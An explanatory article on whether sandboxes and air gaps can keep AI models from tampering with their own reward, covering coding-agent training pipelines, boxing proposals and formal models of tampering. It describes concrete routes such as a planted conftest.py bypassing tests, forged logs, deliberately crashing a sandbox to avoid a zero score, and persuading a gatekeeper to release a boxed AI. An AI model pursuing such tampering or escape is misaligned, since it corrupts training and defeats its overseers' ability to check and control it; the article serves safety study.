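# Can a sandbox or an air gap keep an AI from its own reward signal?

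## What is a reward signal, and where does it sit when an AI is sandboxed?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program tries something, receives a number that scores what it did, and changes so that higher numbers become more likely. That number is the reward signal. AI companies use reinforcement learning to train language models that write code and carry out long tasks with little supervision. They usually run such a model inside a sandbox, a software environment that limits which files, programs and networks the model can reach.

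A model can raise its score by doing the task better or by interfering with whatever produces the score. Researchers call the interference reward tampering. Whether isolation can prevent it by separating the model from the score depends largely on where the score is, and in the systems companies run today, it is in several places.

### Learning from a score

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, use "agent" for the learner and "environment" for everything the learner interacts with. At each step, the agent receives an observation (some representation of the environment's state) and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and a new observation.

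The reward is always a single number. In simple examples from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and a robot in a maze gets −1 for every step before it escapes, so the quickest way out scores best. The learner isn't told which actions are right and has to find out by trying them, as the book's *Introduction* explains.

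An episode is a bounded stretch of interaction, such as one game of chess. For an episode of n steps the total reward, or return, is

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

and the agent's aim is to make E[G] as large as possible, where E stands for the expected value: the average over all the ways the episode might turn out. An action that earns nothing now can therefore be worth taking for what it brings later. That goes for honest preparation, and equally for ten steps spent getting at the scoring program.

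Sutton and Barto treat the computation of the reward as external to the agent, even when both are inside the same robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. This is a rule for setting up the problem, and it doesn't protect a score stored in a file on a real machine that the agent's actions might reach.

### One coding task, from the code to the stored number

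*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox service that Amazon built for training coding agents, and *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system from Huawei. In both, a bug-fixing task consists of a description of the bug, a copy of the project's files and a set of tests. The model works through a harness, a program that carries out its commands and shows it the results. It reads files, edits them and runs code over many turns, and gets a reward only at the end. *SWE-Master* (2026), another project that trains coding agents, uses a typical rule in which the reward is 1 if the submitted change passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

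The reward path starts with the code the AI edits, which has to be inside the sandbox because editing it is the job. An AI can tamper at this point by planting something in the code that affects the grader, the program that scores it. For instance, Python's most common test runner automatically loads any conftest.py file it finds in the project, and such a file can change how the tests run. Amazon's system now removes test-configuration files from submissions because an earlier agent used one to bypass the tests.

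Next, a program records the agent's work. Amazon's training program extracts a patch, a list of the differences between the agent's files and the originals. Huawei's system also logs the model's output as the model produces it, because the harness may later shorten or rewrite the history. Tampering at this stage means making the record show something that did not happen, such as by forging a log that the grader reads. The program that makes the record usually runs outside the sandbox, but much of what it reads comes from inside, where the agent has been working.

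The two designs differ most in the next step, when the grader runs its tests. Huawei's system runs them in the sandbox where the agent worked. It withholds the tests until the agent has stopped, and it reverses any edits the agent made to test files. Amazon's system starts a second sandbox, applies the patch there and restores the official tests. An agent might try to tamper with the grader by rewriting the tests or replacing the tools that run them. In a shared sandbox, it could also leave a program running to interfere with the tests once they arrive.

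A second sandbox is safer, but its isolation needs checking too. Yan and colleagues found that earlier versions of their service accepted commands from anyone on the internal network. In a live check, an unrelated container (a packaged program with its own files) ran commands inside sandboxes that had no outgoing connections. With the same access to a grading sandbox, a program could have changed the reward. Every sandbox now requires its own secret token.

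A message then carries the test results out of the grading sandbox to the training program, which passes a reward to the part that updates the model. Tampering at this stage would mean forging or altering the message. Most of the path lies outside any sandbox, but it starts inside one. Errors can also occur without tampering. One version of Amazon's software could report a failed command as a success if the message arrived in two pieces. Yan and colleagues could not establish how often this happened.

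Last comes the stored number. Huawei's system puts each finished attempt and its reward into a data buffer, from which the trainer reads. The model tries each task several times, and the trainer compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. For example, if seven of eight attempts at a hard task fail honestly and score 0, while one forges a pass and scores 1, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The forgery gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each honest failure about −0.4. A real pass would get the same advantage as the forged one, and that advantage is larger when passes are rarer.

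Overwriting the stored reward would be the most direct form of tampering. It would also be the hardest from inside a sandbox, because the reward is stored in the training machines' memory, and code written by the model would have to escape the sandbox and get into the trainer to change it.

An agent might also interfere with this last point more simply, by crashing its own sandbox. Du and colleagues sensibly give no weight in training to attempts that end in an execution failure, so that broken machines do not distort the learning. If an agent could cause such a failure whenever a task was going badly, the attempt might be left out of training instead of scored zero.

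### Gaming the score and tampering with it

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines reward hacking as getting more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes, and divides it into two kinds. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in the task specification without interfering with the process that produces the reward. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with that process, so the reward no longer measures what it was meant to measure.

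In Sutton and Barto's example of gaming, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them but lose the game. Yan and colleagues found a similar problem in two tasks from a widely used coding benchmark, where an empty patch passed the tests. An agent could have received full marks for submitting nothing, even with every link in the reward path working as built.

Leike and colleagues think a better reward model can in principle solve gaming, while tampering may call for stronger software and hardware around the reward. Isolation is one of these software and hardware protections. It won't stop a chess program from gaming its reward by grabbing pawns, but it does block some shortcuts that leave the grader untouched. Huawei's firewall, for example, is there partly to stop agents from downloading the published fix for the bug.

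Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide tampering further, with the help of a toy world. An agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds there and no rocks. The reward is

reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

with a = +1 and b = −1 as the intended settings. But the two settings are themselves squares on the grid, and each flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it. The best plan for an ordinary reward-maximising agent is to set both to +1 and then collect everything. This is tampering with the reward function, the rule that turns a situation into a number. In the coding task it corresponds to rewriting the tests.

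The grid also contains a user. The settings initially reward rocks by mistake, and the user corrects them if the agent comes by. An agent can keep its mistaken reward by walking around the user. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering and treat it as a form of tampering with the reward function, because the feedback sets the function. Sandboxing calls for considering it separately because the target is a person. Someone who judges an AI's work has to see it, so any sandbox with a human judge must, by design, let the AI's output reach that person.

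In another version of the grid, the reward counts the diamonds shown by the agent's camera. One square sticks a picture of a diamond onto the lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with these pictures and walking to the goal area. The reward function is intact but receives false input, much as it would from a forged log of a coding run.

Whether any of these acts is tampering depends on what the designers assumed. Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the reward function relative to those assumptions, such as that the agent leaves the settings alone. For example, editing a test file is tampering if the agent was supposed to write code that passes the tests, but not if it was asked to change the tests.

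### When the score changes the model and when it does not

So far the score has fed into training. Evaluation uses much the same machinery, with similar tasks and tests, but researchers record the score without using it to update the model. Du and colleagues did both within a single project. During one training run, they stopped 26 times to measure progress on the same set of 500 tasks, and the share solved rose from 63.8% to 68.6%. They used those scores to track how training was going and did not train the model on them.

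When a model forges a pass in training, the reward makes it more likely to forge another. A pass forged in evaluation misleads whoever reads the result but doesn't change the model, unless the developer uses such scores to choose which version to keep. A model can still have a reason to pursue its score during evaluation. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a trained agent keeps acting for the rewards its training led it to expect, even if none ever come. A model that learned to tamper in training could therefore tamper with a test that gives no reward.

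### Sandboxes, air gaps and what they protect

The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *Sandbox*, defines sandboxing as a restricted, controlled environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from all system resources "except those for which the software is authorized". That exception matters because a sandbox is a list of permissions and a mechanism to enforce it. If the test files are on the list, the agent can rewrite them even when the sandbox works perfectly.

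An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and other computers. The usual technical definition requires that two systems have no physical connection and that data crosses between them only by hand. Read literally, that would allow Wi-Fi. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022), a message on a network-security mailing list, quotes a proposal to add "or wirelessly" to the definition.

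Whether an air gap separates a model from its reward depends on where the gap runs. If a company cut its whole training cluster off from the internet, the grader and the stored score could still be on the same side of the gap as the model. To put the gap between the model and its reward, someone would have to carry every piece of work across and every score back. A person carrying files on a USB stick could not keep up with a service like Amazon's, which created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, about 2.6 a second.

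A sandbox can protect the outside world from an AI without protecting the AI's reward signal. This happens when the sandbox is sealed but the tests that determine the reward are inside it, where the AI can edit them. If a model instead has unrestricted internet access and its grader runs on a machine it can't reach, the outside world is exposed but the reward is protected, unless the model finds a route to that machine.

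Amazon's system blocks outgoing traffic from its sandboxes and does the grading elsewhere. But the sandboxes share the core of the operating system with other containers on the same machine, and Yan and colleagues do not claim that the system protects against a malicious one. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working indefinitely as agents grow more capable.

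## Who proposed boxing an AI, and what was the box meant to stop?

Boxing means isolating an AI so that it can affect the world only through a few supervised channels. Most people who proposed it wanted to protect the world outside the box. They feared that an AI would leak information, attack other computers or talk its keepers into releasing it, and they wrote much less about whether the box would keep the AI away from its own reward signal. The clearest warning about the reward signal came in 2016, from researchers who wanted a safe place to test an AI and realised that it might interfere with the test.

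### Lampson's untrusted program

Computer scientists studied how to isolate programs long before powerful AI existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program. A tax program, for example, has to read the customer's private accounts. The customer doesn't want the program's owner to get this data, so the program may communicate only with the customer.

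That is hard to arrange. A program that can't write to any file its owner can read may still send the owner a bill, and it can encode a few bits of the customer's data in the amount. It can also send a message by varying how heavily it uses the machine, which another program can detect from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called this a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information. Even permission to read a file can be enough. If the system stops anyone from writing to a file while another program is reading it, the confined program can signal a 1 by opening the file and a 0 by leaving it closed. The owner's program reads the signal by trying to write to the file.

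Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program keeps no memory between runs and calls no other program. He thought this quite impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. A more usable rule lets the program call other programs if the customer trusts them or if they are confined too. The customer also specifies the bill and the machine's workload in advance, and the operating system enforces both, slowing the program down if necessary. A customer who finds that too expensive can settle for limiting how much information leaks.

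Nothing in this setting learns, so there is no reward to protect. But Lampson did mention a danger that resembles reward tampering: the program might not do its job. He set it aside because he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program, and noted that the customer would at least have the wrong results as evidence. Confinement in Lampson's sense was not meant to catch an AI that does its job badly and also destroys the evidence by forging its test results.

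### The AI-box role-plays

Lampson had no reason to worry about what the program told its own customer. But when the program is an AI much cleverer than the person reading its output, that output is the obvious weak point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2002 that such an AI could use a text-only terminal to persuade a person to let it out of a sealed computer. Some people replied that they could simply refuse, and Yudkowsky offered them a bet.

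Yudkowsky played the AI, and another person played a gatekeeper with sole power to release it. They talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hadn't let the AI out by the end, Yudkowsky would pay them. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002, for $10, and David McFadzean in July, for $20. Both let the AI out.

Yudkowsky wrote down fuller rules after the second game and says he had followed the AI player's rules in both games. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats. A release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking him into typing the right words doesn't count. He can resist by any means, including plain stubbornness, as long as he keeps talking. Neither player may reveal anything about the game except the result unless both agree.

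Yudkowsky then played three more games for higher stakes, with people offering him thousands of dollars if he could get them to let him out. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped playing, with three wins in five games.

The 60% win rate is weak evidence because Yudkowsky played the AI every time, against opponents he had picked. The two losses are consistent with the idea that gatekeepers hold out better when they have real money at risk, but with so few games they could also be luck. The later gatekeepers also seemed to Yudkowsky to be curious about the game, rather than convinced, like the earlier ones, that no AI could sway them.

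A bigger problem is that the transcripts are secret, so nobody else can tell why the gatekeepers gave in. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because readers would say that the argument wouldn't have worked on them, which is probably true. The gatekeepers may have met an argument that would also work on someone guarding a real AI, or one that works only when everyone knows the AI is played by a person. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Other people have since won as the AI. James Babcock's slides on AI containment list a player known as Tuxedage, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another game, whose transcript is also secret.

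The results refute the claim that nobody who had resolved to say no would ever say yes. The AI player was also a human with only a couple of hours, and got no credit for routes that would free a real AI, such as persuading the gatekeeper to accept the blueprint for a dangerous machine.

None of the games tested whether the AI could persuade the gatekeeper to give it a high mark, which seems much easier than persuading him to let it out. A judge has to give marks anyway and may never find out that one was too high, whereas a gatekeeper knows when he has opened the box. So if the role-plays are evidence that conversation can defeat a box, they are at least as worrying for a reward that depends on a human's opinion.

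### Chalmers's simulated world

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a stricter box in a 2009 talk, described in the blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009). He developed the idea in a paper the following year. A singularity here is a runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. Chalmers suggested letting this happen freely inside a simulated world whose laws would prevent any action inside from affecting the outside. People would watch the AI and decide whether it was safe to let into the physical world, where it might harm them or compete with them for energy and space.

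Chalmers then explained why such a box can't be perfect. An AI is useful only if it affects someone. At the very least somebody has to observe it, which lets information out of the box and may change what the observer does. An AI that can talk to the observers might describe all the diseases it could cure if they released it. Even if it can't talk, an AI that has read enough human writing could work out how its observers think, then behave in whatever way would make them let it out.

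Chalmers wanted the box to keep the AI in and information about humans out. Today's language models fail the second condition before anyone puts them in a sandbox, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Chalmers expected a superintelligence to escape if it wanted to, but he still recommended simulated worlds for earlier and weaker systems because he thought they were almost certainly safer than giving an AI a body.

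Chalmers discussed rewards separately, as one way to give a learning system acceptable values. The box would limit what the system could do while people checked those values. In one version of the simulation, one process computes the simulated world and a separate process runs the AI's mind, so the AI could not find its own "brain" by searching its surroundings. Chalmers pointed out that this makes it harder for the AI to alter itself. If the designers stored the reward with the brain, the reward would also be out of reach. But the AI could still influence the people handing out the reward, because they would have to look at what it did.

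### Oracles and yes-or-no answers

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a more practical kind of box in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). It holds an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle has no robot arms or network connection to misuse, but its answers are still a threat because a person reads them and may act on them. The three were generally pessimistic about solving this problem. Armstrong later worked on oracles whose reward ignores the effect of their answers.

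In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) built on Chalmers to give a formal definition of the AI confinement problem, and proposed a protocol for a more secure box. Yampolskiy claimed only that the protocol might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people got some benefit from it. Yampolskiy also suggested limiting the AI's answers to yes or no, and thought that nobody should ever let it out.

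Some arithmetic shows why short answers help. If an AI answers n questions and each has k possible answers, then

number of possible messages = kⁿ

information sent = n × log₂ k bits

Babcock's slides describe a small number of multiple-choice questions as the strictest possible policy. Ten questions with four options each allow 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different messages. That is 20 bits, less than three characters in an ordinary text file, and hardly enough to persuade anyone of anything.

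Narrowing the channel does much less to protect the reward. A coding task's pass-or-fail reward is a single bit, so an AI gets undeserved reward if that bit comes out as 1 when it should have been 0. The AI doesn't need to send a persuasive essay to cause that error, and a channel narrow enough to prevent it would carry no reward at all. A coding agent also couldn't do its job by answering only yes or no, because it has to hand over the code.

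### Bostrom's list of controls

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed boxing as one of several ways to limit what an AI can do. In physical boxing, as John Danaher summarised it for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, developers put the AI in a container and let it act only through devices they have chosen. Unplugging the network cable might not be enough, because an AI could in principle generate radio waves by moving electrons around in its processor and use them to control other devices. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, might stop this. Bostrom also discussed informational boxing, which restricts what the AI can learn and communicate.

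The same list includes reward as a method separate from boxing. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, summarise it as making the AI dependent on a reward mechanism that humans control. This works only while humans control the mechanism, so the mechanism also needs protection. A box could provide some if the mechanism were outside it, with the humans.

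But an AI that depends on people for its reward also has reasons to be dissatisfied with the arrangement. Drawing on Bostrom, Alfonseca and colleagues note that it may not trust them to deliver what they promised, or may worry that they won't notice when it has met its goals. Stronger containment resolves neither worry. One later design also seals the person who gives the reward in the room with the computer.

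Bostrom's other ways of limiting an AI include stunting, which means giving it poor hardware or data, and tripwires, which shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, says that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence. That may be too dismissive, since a delay could be worth having and Yampolskiy had offered his protocol as a delay. None of these methods, then, was meant to be a permanent solution, even for protecting the world.

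### A box for testing an AI

*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, came closest to the problem of the reward. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can handle roughly the range of problems a human can. A sensible developer would test such a system before using it, without yet knowing its goals or abilities. The paper surveys what a container would need for that testing to be safe. The container has to hold the AI and also produce test results the developer can believe. If the AI can change the results, a dangerous system may pass, and the developer may then release it.

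They expected that an AI under test would probably want control of its test environment, even if it wasn't hostile. If the test determines the AI's reward, controlling the test lets it get the reward.

In their Super Mario example, an agent that is supposed to earn points by playing well could instead overwrite its own score. The agent doesn't have to escape from anything to do this, because its job is to act on the game and the score is part of the game.

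An air gap wouldn't help either because, in their words, it "does nothing to preserve the integrity of test data". They drew this distinction between protecting the world and protecting the reward years before companies ran millions of coding agents in sandboxes.

Later work on boxing usually focused on dangers other than an AI reaching its own reward signal. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) followed up with guidelines for building sandbox software. Their paper opens with the dangers of information leaks, social engineering (manipulating people into breaking security) and cyberattacks from inside the container. A review of the field, *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), describes boxing as controlling the interactions between an AGI and humans. That description would cover an AI that flatters a human judge, but not one that edits a score file without involving a human.

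### The proof that containment is incomputable

Alfonseca and colleagues made a broader claim, that total containment is impossible in principle. They posted a first version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, in 2016, several years before the journal article. Their argument relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can solve it in every case.

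The proof supposes that someone has written a perfect harm-checker, Harm(R, D). It takes any program R and any input D, and always reports correctly whether running R on D would harm humans. Now take some other program T, with input I, and build a new program called HaltHarm(T, I), which does the following:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time.

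If T never stops, the new program never gets to its second line and nobody is hurt. If T does stop, people are hurt. So

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE exactly when T halts on I.

The harm-checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Since nothing can do that, the harm-checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containing a program as letting it act when it won't harm humans and stopping it when it will. They also assume that a superintelligence can simulate any other program and has at least one harmful operation available. Containment in this sense requires a perfect harm-checker, which can't exist, so no single algorithm can contain every possible superintelligence.

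The mathematics is sound, but the definition describes a perfect filter, which blocks every harmful program and lets every harmless one through. Most people mean a box that blocks both. The halting problem shows that no program can predict whether any given program will stop, but anyone can make a program stop by switching off the computer after an hour. Lampson had pointed out in 1973 that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, not a property of the program. The customer can cut the tax program off from its owner without predicting what it will do.

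The proof itself assumes a box of this sort. HaltHarm has to run T without hurting anyone, and Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, is isolated from the external world.

A proof that no algorithm can answer a question for every possible program can still leave answers for particular programs. For example, a program that prints one word and ends will halt. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that Turing's result doesn't rule out an algorithm that answers the halting problem for some inputs. Yampolskiy writes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues prove containment unsolvable, "but only for arbitrary programs". But the same work reports a general consensus among researchers that nobody can maintain confinement successfully, and supports this with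 Chalmers's point about observation.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs on connected machines with no proof that any of them is safe, and that nothing terrible has followed. But they worry that a superintelligence may be different. Engineers can prove things about train-scheduling software because both the software and its inputs are tightly restricted. Alfonseca and colleagues think such proof methods will be useless for a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change, because it has to take in something like the state of the whole world.

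The theorem is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever certify a superintelligence as harmless and then release it. It also matters whenever people want to use what a boxed AI produces, because somebody has to decide what is safe to let out, and no procedure will decide correctly every time. But keeping the AI in the box requires only a sandbox it can't escape, not a certificate that it is harmless, and whether a particular sandbox has a hole is an engineering question.

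The theorem is about harm to humans, not rewards, but similar reasoning applies to a grader. Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues also discuss, extends Turing's result to any non-trivial property of what a program does, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Interfering with a test is such a property, so nobody can write a scanner that always correctly determines whether code submitted by an AI will tamper with its grader. Amazon's engineers didn't need such a scanner because their system removes test-configuration files from every submission, harmless or not.

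## Is an agent's controller part of its environment?

Here, an agent's controller means whoever or whatever issues the agent's reward and can stop it, including the operator, the grading program and the machines they use. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* mentions in a footnote that control engineers use the word for the agent itself. A controller has to observe an agent's work to grade it, so the agent always has some effect on the controller. If the controller is part of the agent's environment, no sandbox or air gap can separate the two completely. Whether isolation protects the reward then depends on what the agent can do with the contact that remains.

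### Where the textbook draws the boundary

Sutton and Barto treat anything an agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment, including its reward. By this rule, even a robot's own motors and sensors are part of the environment, so the boundary between agent and environment lies inside the robot's body.

The textbook definition counts anything an agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment, so the controller is part of the environment. This boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, but the agent may have a great deal of influence beyond it or hardly any. A robot can't make its motor move in any way at all, but it can burn the motor out. Similarly, an agent that can't set its reward to any number it chooses may still be able to break the program that computes the reward.

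The boundary is also partly a matter of choice. The textbook gives the example of a driver, whose actions could be muscle twitches, presses on the pedals, the turning force on the tyres or decisions about where to go. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers a program that processes the data before the agent learns from it. Engineers can count that program as part of the agent or part of the environment, and Jiang points out that the agent's value function (the reward it can expect from each situation) depends on which they pick. Redrawing the boundary doesn't change how the hardware is connected.

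Bengio and colleagues seem to contradict the textbook, because they write that reinforcement learning theory assumes the reward mechanism is outside the agent's environment. The difference is mostly one of wording. The theory describes a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP, in which a fixed rule gives the probability of each next state s′ and reward r after the agent takes action a in state s:

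p(s′, r | s, a)

An action affects which reward the agent gets, but no action can change the rule that determines the reward. On a real computer, the rule is a program and its result is a number in memory. Bengio and colleagues argue that the computer storing this number is in the agent's environment, like everything else the agent might act on.

A designer could include the grader's files in the state s. Overwriting them would then be another action that leads to a high reward. The formula would still hold, but nothing in it would mark the action as cheating. Everitt and colleagues note that tampering with the reward function can't be defined in an ordinary MDP, because someone first has to specify which part of the environment is the reward function.

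### The argument in four steps

The case against perfect isolation doesn't depend on where anyone draws the boundary:

1. A reward comes from a physical process, such as a person pressing a button or a program writing a number to memory.
2. A useful reward has to depend on what the agent does.
3. So a chain of causes runs from the agent to its controller.
4. A box can narrow this chain, but can't cut it without making the reward uninformative.

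*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that even something as abstract as the score in a board game needs a sensor or a set of transistors to compute it. An agent with enough freedom to act could tamper with that hardware and give itself points.

To see why the reward has to depend on the agent, suppose it doesn't. Then for any two actions a and b,

E[R | a] = E[R | b]

so every way of behaving is equally good and the agent has nothing to learn. A grader that flipped a coin would be perfectly safe from the agent's influence, but training would reinforce whichever attempts happened to come up heads.

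Information theory makes the last step more precise. Let A be what the agent does, W the work that reaches the grader and R the reward. If the agent can affect the reward only through W, then

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; W)

where I is the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about the other. The reward can't reveal more about the agent's behaviour than the grader received. If a wall lets nothing through, the right-hand side is zero and so is the left.

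A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, but a grader usually needs far more information than that to decide between pass and fail. To check whether a bug is fixed, for example, it needs the whole patch.

The one exception is offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns entirely from data collected before it did anything. Its actions can't affect rewards that are already recorded. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) accept in *REALab* that this removes or severely limits the opportunities for tampering. But they expect realistic projects to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which lets the agent influence the next batch of data. The coding agents that Amazon and Huawei train get rewards for their own attempts, so the exception doesn't apply to them.

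### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau asked in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) what would happen if an agent had complete control over what it observed. They started from AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it helps in working out what a perfect learner would do.

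They placed a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent acts on the world and also supplies a small program d for the box to run. The agent then sees

observation = d(what the world sent)

At the start, d passes everything through unchanged. After that the agent can make it show anything, including a perfect score.

Ring and Orseau considered four agents with different aims. The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to report the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. The goal-seeking agent gets credit when its observations show that it has reached a goal, so it uses the box to feed itself those observations. The prediction-seeking agent gets credit for predicting what it will see next, so it makes the box produce predictable observations. Only the knowledge-seeking agent does not consistently choose to use the box. It learns most from observations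 it couldn't have predicted, and it would learn little from the output of its own program.

For the reinforcement-learning agent, the calculation is short. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box being there, and m the average reward it expects if the box is there and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth more than P × 1. Leaving it alone is worth less than P × m + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes a perfect reward whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

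P > 1 / (2 − m)

The agent needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists if honest work earns an average of 0.5, and about 91% sure if it earns 0.9.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems. They also assume that the agent controls the delusion box from the beginning, which is what a sandbox is meant to prevent. The delusion box therefore shows what certain agents would do with full control over their inputs, but gives no evidence that a sandboxed agent could get that control.

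It also fits today's language models imperfectly. A coding model's reward goes from the grader to the training program and usually doesn't appear in the model's observations. The model could fill its own screen with fake test passes and still get a stored reward of 0. To affect training, it would have to put the false information somewhere that influences the reward, such as a log that the grader reads.

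Bill Hibbard proposed to deal with the delusion box by changing the agent so that it calculates its score from its own model of the world instead of from its raw observations. A faked observation would then gain it nothing. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but adds that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself trying to dry his hair.

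### Agents that their environment runs

In the delusion box, the agent is still outside the environment. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed that separation in two stages. They first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, which could then rewrite them, but kept an imaginary outside computer to run the code. They called this a space-embedded agent. They then removed the outside computer as well, so that the environment performs all of the agent's computation, and called the result a space-time-embedded agent.

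Their formula for the value of such an agent is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here πₜ is the version of the agent at step t, and ρ is the probability that the environment produces that version next. The function u scores the history so far, γₜ is the weight given to that step, and the sum covers every possible πₜ. The formula has no separate symbols for actions and observations because there is no longer a channel between agent and environment. Programmers choose the first version, π₁, and the environment produces every later one.

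Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the agent as a patch of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which simple rules turn cells on and off. Once the grid starts running, the patch may drift or mix with its surroundings, and the boundary between agent and environment "may quickly blur or disappear".

Real AI systems partly resemble this, because a company's machines run the model and the company can alter it or switch it off. But the controller's power over the agent doesn't give the agent any power over the controller. Orseau and Ring observe that an embedded agent affects its environment merely by computing. Lampson had earlier described programs that use this effect to send messages by varying a machine's workload. Such effects endanger the reward only if something on the reward path responds to them.

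*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through a screen, affects it only by pressing buttons, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy is "playing real life". She has no well-defined channels for input and output, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Most theories of rational agents describe agents like Alexei, but every physical AI is in Emmy's position.

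A sandbox is meant to make Emmy's situation more like Alexei's by giving her a screen and a few buttons. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that rearranging the reward hardware would be enough. They imagine programmers who press a button whenever AIXI does something they like, then consider building the button into the agent as a sealed box that decides the rewards itself. Even if the box punished attempts to modify it, they expect that an agent that understood the setup would try to take control of it. They prefer to have the box evaluate the agent's plans, because a plan to hack the box would then need the box's approval. Someone would still have to specify what the box should approve.

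An agent is embedded in its environment, so a wall around it is one more physical object in the agent's world. Being embedded does not by itself lead to tampering, since even a pocket calculator is embedded. How well the wall works depends on how it is built and on what the agent can do.

### The Corrupt Feedback MDP

Kumar and colleagues wanted a model in which tampering could happen. They start from an ordinary MDP and drop what they call the secure feedback assumption, which is that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward. They then add a corruption function c, which can alter feedback on its way to the agent. Their Corrupt Feedback MDP also lets the agent ask questions and receive other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations. When the feedback is simply a reward, the two models compare as follows, where S is the state, A the action and S′ the next state:

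| | Ordinary MDP | Corrupt Feedback MDP |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | r(S, A) | r(S, A) |
| What the agent learns from | r(S, A) | c(S′, A, r(S, A)) |
| Can the agent alter the feedback? | No | Yes, by changing S′ |
| What researchers judge the agent by | The reward it receives | The true reward, which it may never see |

The function c depends on S′, the state that the agent's action has just helped bring about. In a bug-fixing task, S′ includes every file in the sandbox. If the agent leaves the bug in place and plants a file that makes the tests pass, the true reward is 0, but c maps it to 1. An ordinary MDP can't represent the difference between these two rewards.

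The model is incomplete because it covers corruption only in the output of the feedback process. It assumes that the inputs are intact, which would be false if a log were forged. Kumar and colleagues' REALab software, a simulated world for testing agents, also allows corrupted inputs.

Their model builds on the corrupt reward MDP of Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which covers reward gaming as well as tampering. The 2017 paper contains a theorem about agents that know nothing about where their rewards might be corrupt. It measures an agent by its regret, meaning how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew all the facts. If any reward could be corrupt in any way, then for every agent

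worst-case regret ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any agent

The proof pairs each possible world with a second one, where a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the reward signal is corrupted so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so it can do well in one only by doing badly in the other.

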